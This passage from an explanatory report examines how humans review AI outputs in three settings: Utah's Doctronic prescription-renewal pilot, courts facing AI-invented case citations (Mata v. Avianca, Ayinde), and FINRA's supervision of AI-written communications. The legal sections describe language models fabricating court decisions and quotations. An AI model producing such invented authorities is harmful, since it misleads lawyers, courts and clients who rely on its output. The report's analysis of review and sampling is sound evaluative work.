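The figures have important limits because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The physicians also judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. As with g-AMIE's interviews, they could not see the answer to a question the AI never asked. If the AI didn't ask about recent head injuries, for example, it and the physician could both agree to renew a blood thinner for a patient who had just hit her head.

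Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. This is a sensible use of expert feedback, but the change would affect the most doubtful cases and could let through some of the 193 cases that physicians wanted to see. The office seems aware of this risk, since it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

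### Why the agreement rate rose to 97%

The state also published a higher figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician found appropriate. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and must therefore have agreed with the AI in about two thirds of those cases.

This procedure can only raise the agreement rate. The combined rate is

a + (1 − a) × b

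Here a is the share of cases in which the first physician agrees with the AI, and b is the share of disputed cases in which the second physician sides with the AI. Since b cannot be negative, the result is never lower than a. If both physicians decided by tossing a coin, the rate of agreement with the AI would be 50% after the first review and 75% after the second.

A fairer procedure would also give the second physician cases that the first had approved. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, and the first physician approves 910 and disputes 90. The second physician approves 60 of the disputed cases, which produces the 97%. If she also reviewed the 910 approved cases and found that 46 of them (5%) needed more information, the AI's agreement rate would be 92.4%, counting her verdict in every case. The 5% is hypothetical because the state's figures do not include a second review of approved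 cases. But the approved cases are the ones in which the AI and the first physician may have missed the same problem, and in phase 1 these renewals go straight to the pharmacy.

The higher figure still suggests that many of the disputes were about how cautious to be, on which physicians also differ with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Agreement among reviewers is a better benchmark than 100% agreement. The comparison would be more convincing with a correction for chance agreement, because physicians who approve nearly every request will usually agree with one another and with the AI, whether or not they read carefully.

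Whether a system passes could depend on which agreement figure is used. In a newer Utah pilot, Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments, and physicians must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases before review can become lighter. Doctronic does not have to meet this standard, but it would fail on the first physician's verdict (91%) and pass on the combined figure (97%). The Nolla pilot also requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription in its first stage, which avoids the one-sided second review if neither physician sees the other's verdict.

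### How much 250 cases can prove

Suppose that physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors at all. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of 250 renewals without an error is

(1 − p)^250

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so the 95% confidence limit is a true rate of no more than about 1.2%. When no errors are found, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases, here 3/250. A perfect record in phase 1 would therefore be compatible with 12 wrong renewals in every 1,000. If the next 1,000 cases were also free of errors, the limit would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

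This calculation assumes that physicians notice every error. If they notice only a third, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment with drafted messages, the true error rate could be about 3.6% even when physicians detect no errors in 250 renewals. Utah could measure the share its reviewers notice by planting errors in the cases they see, such as a drug interaction the AI appears to have overlooked.

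The 250 cases also have to resemble the cases that follow. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients would average little more than one case per drug, and most cases would involve common drugs. Hundreds of good renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence of how well the AI renews blood thinners. The change to separate counts for each medication group is therefore an improvement. The drug list in the agreement has at least nine classes. If the office uses them as its groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group leaves phase 1, and rarely used drugs will stay under full review longest.

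The evidence also applies only to the version that physicians tested. If Doctronic tunes the AI to approve more renewals, it will approve some cases that the old version would have escalated. An error-free record from before the change cannot show that the AI handles those cases safely.

### What a 10% sample misses

In phase 3, physicians check between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals in a month and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. About ten patients receive a wrong renewal. A random 10% sample contains 100 renewals, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

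1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The month's 10% sample therefore has a 63% chance of including at least one error. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance. If physicians notice only a third of the errors they review, the chance that they find one in the 10% sample falls to about 28%.

A steady problem is easier to detect over a year. Twelve monthly samples of 100 renewals would almost certainly include several errors, which can reveal the problem if someone combines the results. But on average nine in ten wrong renewals fall outside the sample, so sampling protects few of the patients who receive them.

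A purely random sample may also include few of the renewals where errors would do the most harm. If 20 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners, a 10% sample will contain two of them on average, and about one month in eight it will contain none. Physicians could instead check every blood thinner renewal and a smaller share of allergy tablet renewals, for about the same effort. The agreement adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but this would miss confident wrong approvals, because the AI escalates the cases it flags as difficult. The plan also includes a model grader that reads every patient interaction, which could help find these errors if physicians regularly check its verdicts too.

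### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physicians' licences, signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also objected to the idea that renewals are routine, because a physician renewing a drug should consider whether the dose is still right, the drug still works and side effects have appeared. Patients who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

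The state refused the next day. Two officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the AI asks about the things the Board listed. They saw no need to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every renewal, and added that the office could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the Board to examine the data and future proposals.

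This is a reasonable answer for phase 1, although it assumes that the reviewing physicians catch most errors. It does not address the Board's main concern about what happens when the AI renews prescriptions without a physician's prior approval. The officials could only promise that this would not begin until the system had been shown to be safe.

The office gave a fuller answer in its May memorandum, where it considered whether the AI needs access to patients' medical records. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether her kidneys have got worse or a specialist has told her to stop taking a drug. The office argues that ordinary renewals often rely on little information too. Physicians covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without contacting the prescriber.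 But the office concedes that a local pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the drugs Doctronic renews are used to treat.

The office decided against requiring access to records because this would exclude many patients without a regular doctor. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and record why any decline. It also argued that the list already excludes the drugs for which recent test results matter most. But the same memorandum proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values before renewing three blood thinners, and a recent blood test before renewing chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. For these drugs at least, the office seems to share the Board's view that a renewal is a clinical decision.

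### Agreement and safety

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in a June letter to the Board that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently, and that the disputed renewals were a reason to keep physicians involved. It urged the Board to oppose renewals without a physician's approval until independent evidence showed them to be safe. It said this evidence should cover whether the AI misses important problems, causes medication errors or works less well for some groups of patients.

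The College is right about agreement rates, since even a 99% rate could hide a dangerous pattern if the remaining 1% were all patients with failing kidneys. But the state has not relied on the rates alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated the risk in each disagreement, and none of the reported cases was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate".

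This evidence is encouraging but limited. Doctronic rated the cases itself, and it rated only those in which someone had already disagreed with the AI. Having few incident reports is also weak evidence of safety, because patients may not connect a new symptom with a renewal three weeks earlier. A stronger test would compare patients' hospital visits and medication problems after an AI renewal with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic.

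Such a comparison could also favour the AI. Patients who run out of medicine because they cannot get an appointment may also be harmed, and the Board does not weigh that risk in its letter. The office had no robust evidence of benefits at the time of the status report because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

### Liability and the growth of the program

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, raised different concerns in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her view that the pilot had meaningful safeguards but little evidence from before the launch, no plans for independent evaluation and unclear responsibility for errors. In its application, Doctronic had cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the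 clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study, whose authors included Doctronic's founders, did not test renewals.

Mello's criticism on liability was well founded. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its slides for the Board later listed changes to the terms. The office also requires companies to insure themselves or buy malpractice cover. Patients can still sue, but Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Mello as saying that courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases.

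It is less clear what responsibility the physician named on the prescription carries. The office tells patients in its FAQ that licensed professionals carry responsibility and that their licensing standards are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the agreement. If a physician has no direct contact with the patient, the licensing regulator promises not to enforce several conduct rules against her merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal. The patient could still sue her, but the regulator would have given up one way to make sure she takes the role seriously.

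Mello also feared that patients would miss check-ups, because physicians often use an expiring prescription to bring them in. Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber to the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), so the prescriber may not know that the patient no longer needs to come in for one. The agreement preserves some of these visits by limiting how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician.

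Her warning about "scope creep", in which approval for one narrow use quickly leads to much wider use, has partly come true. Utah has approved AI renewals by two more companies, Legion Health and August AI. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state also authorised Nolla Health's AI to issue initial prescriptions, not just renewals. The office had about 40 further proposals to evaluate when it met the Board. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs to Doctronic's list once the system has proved safe.

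The state has also strengthened its supervision by commissioning a third party to evaluate the Doctronic pilot and validate the company's data, and by setting up a working group with the Board. It now consults a network of physicians, researchers and lawyers that includes Mello, although the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* states that the office makes every decision itself. The independent evaluation will be most useful if its reviewers also examine renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved, and if the office waits for the results before it lets any medication group leave phase 1.

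The rules for the Nolla pilot are also stricter about severe adverse events, which immediately return the system to full review by physicians. The Doctronic agreement has no such automatic step, so after a serious error in phase 3, physicians would keep checking 5% to 10% of renewals until the company or the office decided otherwise.

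## Invented citations in court filings, and a law firm run by AI

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Language models sometimes invent such decisions, with party names, dates and quotations, and these reach a judge if the lawyer who signs the document doesn't look them up. Opposing lawyers have the skill and a strong motive to check citations, whereas a patient can rarely tell that a clinic's message is wrong. Courts have therefore exposed many failed reviews, and their judgments often set out who checked what.

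### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the reply with ChatGPT, which invented several of the cases he cited. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that New York federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that LoDuca had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but had not opened any of the cases. LoDuca had been Schwartz's colleague for more than 25 years and trusted his work.

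Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel searched for them without success and ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz prepared a second document with excerpts that ChatGPT had also written, and LoDuca signed it. One excerpt, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

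Schwartz had looked for the full Varghese decision and failed to find it. He assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". He trusted ChatGPT over his own search, which had correctly found nothing, and this is an extreme case of automation bias.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

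### The English High Court's judgment in Ayinde

The best-known English case began when a homeless man sought temporary housing from the London borough of Haringey. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. Haringey's solicitor couldn't find them, had a barrister search as well, and wrote twice to the law centre representing the man. The law centre, a charity with few staff, did not normally check its barristers' citations. The man's barrister drafted its reply, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators.

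Two senior judges then considered whether to go further. In the resulting judgment, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) held that lawyers who research with AI, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. One such source, the National Archives' database of judgments, is free.

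The barrister denied using AI, but later said she might have read AI summaries among her search results without realising what they were. In the court's view, she had either deliberately cited invented cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and both would be contempt of court. It still decided against contempt proceedings, partly because a short hearing could not easily settle the facts. Sharp also warned the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers that courts would ask what they had done to prevent such filings.

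### Decisions in 2026

Sanctions in 2026 have varied widely. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, summarises two American appeals. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have faced a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Lawyers may also have to pay those who uncover their false citations, and these payments can be much larger than the fines. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his.

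A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by filing authorities that AI had invented, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors. The short notice reduced his punishment, but he still had a duty to check the brief.

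Lawyers can also cite an invented case without meaning to use AI. In England, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Specialist products don't fully prevent the problem either. In *United States v. Farris*, counsel had used CoCounsel, a research tool made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in older versions of legal research systems. A firm that checks only the citations it knows came from a chatbot will therefore miss some invented ones.

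### What the database of cases can and cannot show

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). A case can be included even if the court imposed no sanction.

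The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases. The number of entries is roughly

A × f × n × r

Here A is the number of filings written with AI, f is the share of them that contain invented material, n is the share of those that somebody notices, and r is the share of noticed cases that lead to a decision Charlotin finds. Only their product, the number of entries, is known. If f halved while A doubled, that number would stay the same.

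The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models. That is plausible, but part of the fall may only reflect the time decisions take to reach the database. Vaquill reported 2,184 entries on 10 October, so Charlotin had added 150 by 23 November. At most 117 of these are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 are older decisions. The figures for the latest quarters will probably rise as he finds more.

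The database is more useful for showing who gets caught. In October it had 1,492 American entries, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64% of its 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, since nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI.

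Human error makes invented citations hard to detect in a count of all filings. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) summarises a search through millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before generative AI, with no spike. AI may still have made a difference. If one filing in every 1,000 consisted entirely of invented citations, the defective share would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to see among so many typing mistakes. But the steady rate does suggest that invented cases are still a small share of defective citations.

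In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that did not exist, or that paired one case's name with another's reference, fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher rate. Real errors probably cluster, so fewer briefs would be affected, but even the best version's citations were too unreliable to file unchecked. The study did not include models from 2026, so its results don't contradict Charlotin's explanation for this year's fall.

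### How much checking the rules require

In American federal courts, the main duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel described this as a "gatekeeping role" and held that an invented decision is not existing law. The rule also normally makes the firm jointly responsible for what its lawyers file.

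Rule 11 predates generative AI and does not list the checks a lawyer must make. The American Bar Association, the largest American lawyers' organisation, gave more specific advice in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. It said the level of verification depends on "the [generative AI] tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill. It also told managers to set clear policies on using such tools. The opinion sets no numerical standard, such as a percentage of outputs to check.

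Sampled review may be enough for some legal work. A firm that has thoroughly tested a tool on contract summaries might reasonably check only some of the next 500, at least for a first overview. But every citation in a court brief needs checking, because the lawyer's signature covers them all and one invented case can harm both the client and the lawyer.

Some courts have spelled out the duty. Florida's rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, while the federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered requiring a certificate about AI use and rejected the idea. Florida's approach seems better than a certificate because it also covers invented cases from sources the lawyer did not recognise as AI. It is hard to say whether any such rule has made lawyers more careful. Garner points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers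 check citations, so the share of invented citations they catch is unknown.

### The four steps of a citation check

Fully checking a citation means confirming that the case exists, that any quotation is really in it, that it supports the point and that it is still good law. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI can do most of these checks. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs written before 2022 and let models search legal databases to find them. The best model, GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors in the test. The figures in the first row of this table come from an earlier round of results, reported in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

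| Step | How to check | Errors that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Look up the name and reference together | 100% of nonexistent citations, 97.1% of mismatched names |
| The quotation is in it | Search the text of the decision | 95.2% of altered quotations |
| It supports the point | Read the decision | 83.2% of misrepresented cases |
| It is still good law | Look for later decisions that overturned or limited it | Not tested |

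A lawyer can check that a case exists by entering its reference into a free tool such as Citation Lookup, run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The case name must match too, because an invented case can carry a real case's reference. In *Ayinde*, one invented housing case had the reference of a real decision about a charity's business rates, and the invented Varghese decision also used a real case's reference. A failed search does not prove that AI invented the case, because the reference may contain a typing error, but the lawyer should not cite the case in a filing until she has found the decision.

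Once the cited decision is open, a lawyer can check that it contains the quotation by searching for a few words, which takes seconds. She should then compare the whole passage, because a model may change only a word or two. She also has to check the page number. Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors for GPT-5 to find. It caught only 52.8% of them, partly because free databases often lack the page numbering of the printed reports.

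These two steps are cheap because they have a definite answer and require almost no legal judgement. If each case takes two minutes, a trained assistant can check a brief that cites 20 cases in 40 minutes. The check catches nearly every invented case and costs a few dollars per citation, so under the earlier rule for when a review pays for itself, it is worth making even when invented cases are rare.

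**It supports the point.** To check this, someone has to read the decision and understand what the court decided, on which facts, and which remarks were asides. If that takes 20 minutes per case, checking the same brief takes almost seven hours. The dermatologists faced a similar problem when a cited passage seemed to support the AI's wrong answer.

Deleting the visible errors from a filing can make the remaining ones harder to catch. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in a Delaware court, lawyers admitted that they had revised a brief with AI without verifying its citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they filed a correction that removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false accounts of the cases. The new version would have more easily passed a check for nonexistent cases and false quotations. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which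 led to the penalty of more than $110,000 mentioned earlier, the judge treated a similar correction as a coverup. Those lawyers had deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law the cases were supposed to support.

A lawyer who cites a decision has to check that it is still good law, because a later court may have overturned it. Research services sell citators, which are tools that list later decisions and flag warnings, and Free Law Project is building a free one. A court may have overturned a flagged decision on only one point, so the lawyer still has to work out whether the part she relies on still applies.

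AI can help with these last two steps without replacing the lawyer. GPT-5 missed about one misrepresentation in six, and its reported scores imply that only about 41% of the citations it flagged contained a planted error. A few of the others contained real mistakes that the human authors had missed, but most were presumably false alarms that wasted the reviewer's time. The share of false alarms would be even higher in real briefs, because they contain fewer errors than the test, where about a quarter of the citations were faulty.

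All four steps together cover only what the brief contains. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A brief can also omit a decision that goes against the client. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome, but checking the listed citations won't reveal that one is missing.

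### Garfield.Law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority, England's regulator of solicitors, dealt with invented citations differently when it authorised the AI law firm Garfield.Law in 2025. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to the regulator, the firm's system cannot propose case law. This restriction avoids invented citations instead of relying on a reviewer to catch them.

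This restriction matters little in most debt claims, which usually depend on facts and procedure. A plumber whose customer has not paid uploads the invoice and any contract. The system checks whether he has waited too long to sue and whether the customer's company seems solvent, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. It then drafts a reminder for £2 or a formal letter threatening a claim for £7.50, and asks him to review the facts before sending it. If the customer still doesn't pay, it can file the claim, answer a defence and prepare the papers for a hearing, where the plumber has to argue the case himself.

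Garfield combines a language model with an expert system, software that follows rules written by specialists. Its rules follow the court's procedure, which limits the steps the model can lead a user through. The model could still misread a contract or describe a dispute inaccurately, even if it never cites a case.

#### Who checks the work

The client must approve every step. A client who fitted a boiler, for example, can confirm that he did the work and what he charged, but he usually can't tell whether the system has calculated the time limit correctly or answered the customer's defence well. His approval is user feedback on the facts, and someone else has to provide the expert review.

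That person is Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm. In Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, he said he was checking everything before it went out and would later move to "a risk-based sampling approach". The Law Gazette noted that he could not feasibly check every output himself if the system became widely used. If each document took him three minutes, 200 documents a day would take ten hours.

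Young still seemed to be checking everything some time after the launch, because the host of the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Garfield Law* introduced him as the solicitor who reviews all the platform's outputs. On the podcast, the founders said that the system exchanges documents with the court electronically and that they use language models to find where something went wrong for a user. They also meet the regulator every quarter.

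Utah's agreement with Doctronic at least sets a number of cases for each phase of review. Young's only stated test for reducing his checks is that he is confident in the results, and he has not said what error rate would satisfy him. He is also the firm's chief executive and compliance officer, so he decides when to reduce the checks and runs the business that would save time by reducing them. The regulator can question that decision at the quarterly meetings, but it could do so better if it required the firm to report the number and kinds of errors he corrects.

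The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. Responsibility is clearer than in Utah, where the licensing regulator promised not to enforce some rules against the physician named on a renewal. The SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, argued that the regulator could not "pull up the drawbridge" on services that might help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Young similarly argues that small businesses fail to collect billions of pounds each year because hiring a solicitor would cost too much.

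#### What a sample should include

As with Utah's renewals, a random sample of Garfield's documents could be mostly routine ones. A mistake in a £2 reminder is usually easy to correct. Replies to a defence need more attention because the model has to respond to the defendant's account of the facts.

Default judgments may need the closest check. If the customer doesn't respond to the claim, Garfield applies for a judgment, and the court can order payment without examining whether he owes the money. He may have ignored the letters, or he may have moved house and never received them. In *Mata* and *Ayinde*, the opposing lawyers found the invented cases, but an undefended claim has no opponent to notice a wrong date or amount.

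Young has mentioned small housing repair claims as a possible next area. These are likely to involve more argument than debt claims about what the law requires, in this case of a landlord, so the ban on proposing case law would limit the firm more. If the SRA relaxed the ban, a solicitor would have to read the proposed cases, which the firm mostly avoids having to do in debt claims.

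## How financial firms supervise AI-written communications and advice

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates American broker-dealers, the firms that trade investments for customers. Its rules on reviewing messages long predate AI-written ones. They require a supervisor to approve some messages before use and let firms review only a sample of others. In its answers to common questions about these rules, FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or AI wrote them.

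### Which messages need approval before use

Rule 2210, in FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, sorts written messages by who receives them.

| Audience | Category | Review |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Retail communication | A registered principal approves it before use, with some exceptions |
| 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | Correspondence | The firm decides by risk what to review before sending |
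| Only institutional investors, such as governments and large pension plans | Institutional communication | The firm sets its own review procedures |

A registered principal is a supervisor who has qualified with FINRA for a particular kind of business. The qualification has to fit the product, so a principal qualified only for mutual funds and similar products is not allowed to approve advertisements for every type of investment. California's AB 3030, by contrast, lets any licensed health professional review a message to a patient.

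The rule gives no reason for basing its categories on audience, but they make sense. Checking an email takes the same time whether it goes to five customers or 5,000, while an error can do far more harm in the larger mailing. Institutions also employ people who can recognise misleading claims that most retail investors would miss.

A retail communication does not need prior approval if it neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services, such as a commentary on the day's market. Posts in interactive online forums are also exempt. The firm supervises both in the same way as correspondence.

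FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a firm that does not review all correspondence before it is sent to train its staff in its procedures, document the training and check that staff follow them. A principal must carry out the reviews or take responsibility for the people they delegate them to. The record of each review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem.

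FINRA's rule adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". AB 3030 has no such warning, and neither specifies how much review is enough. FINRA's rule also bars supervisors from supervising their own activities or reporting to the people they supervise. A firm too small to comply must document why. Garfield.Law's founder both checks the system's output and runs the business, so he would probably have to do this if his firm were a broker-dealer.

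### An AI-drafted email about a fund

Suppose a broker-dealer uses a model to draft a message to 5,000 customers about a bond fund. The draft says that the fund has returned 6% a year and will keep providing steady income. A principal must approve the message before the firm sends it because it promotes a product to more than 25 retail investors.

The principal should reject the promise of steady income, because Rule 2210 forbids firms to imply that past performance will recur. She also has to look for omissions, because the rule prohibits leaving out a material fact if this makes the message misleading. Since the email cites the 6% figure, it must include standardised performance figures and the fund's costs. These omissions are easier to find than the missing advice in the ketoacidosis draft, because she can work from a list of required disclosures. But she would not learn from the list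 that this fund has lent heavily to one struggling company.

After approving the email, she records her name and the date, and the firm keeps a copy. Because the email promotes a specific fund, the firm must also file it with FINRA within ten business days of first use. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), staff took 15 business days on average to review such filings in 2025. FINRA's objections could therefore arrive five weeks after customers read the email.

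If an adviser sent the same draft to only 20 customers, it would be correspondence and might go out without a supervisor reading it. If she sent it to ten more within 30 days, it would become a retail communication and need approval. The ban on misleading claims applies in both cases.

### A chatbot reply about the same fund

Suppose a customer asks the firm's chatbot whether to move her retirement savings into the fund. FINRA says chatbot messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. An answer written for one customer would normally be correspondence, so the firm needs procedures for reviewing such answers, but no principal has to approve this one in advance. If the chatbot gave the same promotional paragraph to more than 25 customers within 30 days, a principal would probably have to approve it.

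This creates a gap when a model writes a new answer for each customer. If it has the fund's fees wrong, it can give 5,000 customers the wrong figure, each in different words. Each reply looks like a letter to one person, but together they can do as much harm as a mass email. A principal would have read the mass email before anyone received it, but may read only a sample of the replies, after customers have acted on them. A firm could narrow the gap by having a principal approve a description of the fund and restricting the chatbot to quoting it.

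The correspondence rules also rely on training the people who write the letters. The nearest equivalent for a model is to test it before launch and monitor it afterwards. In the notice, FINRA accepts that AI communication tools can be part of a sound supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor them.

If the chatbot recommends moving the savings, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest also applies. It requires a broker-dealer to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation. The firm could keep the chatbot from making such recommendations by having it pass these questions to an adviser.

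Rule 3110 also requires firms to respond to one kind of user feedback, the written complaint. Firms must check incoming messages for complaints, and must record, acknowledge and answer each one. This helps correct an error such as a wrong fee only if the customer notices it and writes to the firm.

### What principals' approval misses

A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it, so FINRA's filing records show how often faults remain after expert review. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 mandatory filings of communications that firms had already begun to use and found 10% noncompliant. Among first-year filings from new member firms, which must file much of their advertising before use, the share was 69% (889 of 1,295).

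Principals approved about 17,000 communications that reached the public with at least one fault that FINRA's staff later found. The principals' detection rate is unknown, because nobody counted the faults they corrected before filing. "Noncompliant" covers technical violations as well as misleading claims. The much higher noncompliant share at new firms suggests that principals need experience of how FINRA applies the rules as well as a qualification. It may also reflect poorer drafts, or the wider range of material that new firms have to file.

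### The proposal to end mandatory approval

In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would decide, based on risk, which categories need prior approval, much as it already does for institutional communications. Research reports for retail investors would still need review before use. Comments closed on 11 September, and any rule change needs the SEC's approval.

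AI is one of two main reasons for the proposal. FINRA says it can be hard to tell which standard applies to an AI-generated message, and that the speed and volume of such messages make this harder. Some commenters argued that requiring a principal's approval does not fit with firms' extensive use of AI to review messages. The other reason is social media, where fixed posts and live conversation have become harder to tell apart.

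The proposal could improve review if firms spend the saved time on riskier emails. Suppose a principal spends 15 minutes on each of 400 AI-drafted emails a month, or 100 hours in total. If 300 of them advertise simple products and she checks only a tenth of those, she would spend seven and a half hours on them and could spend about 55 minutes on each of the 100 riskier emails. But if the firm gave her other work and she still spent 15 minutes on each riskier email, customers would lose some protection without gaining any.

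FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the message and any history of problems. The list does not include whether AI wrote the text, although the notice says that firms may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate an AI tool. Firms would have to keep evidence that they followed their procedures, but they would not have to show that a category of messages had a low error rate before they stopped approving those messages in advance. They could measure the error rate beforehand by counting how often principals correct drafts in each category.

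FINRA does not expect a material loss of investor protection, but it gives no estimate of how many faulty messages principals now stop. It would also let firms file advertisements containing their own fund rankings after using them, rather than before as they must now, but its evidence for this change is weaker than it looks. FINRA calls the 13% noncompliance rate for these advertisements relatively low, compared with 24% for all communications that firms filed before use. But new firms' filings account for more than 80% of the noncompliant ones in that larger group. Other fund communications, which firms may already file after use, had a rate of about 10%, slightly lower than the rate for the ranking advertisements.

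### FINRA's advice on monitoring and AI agents

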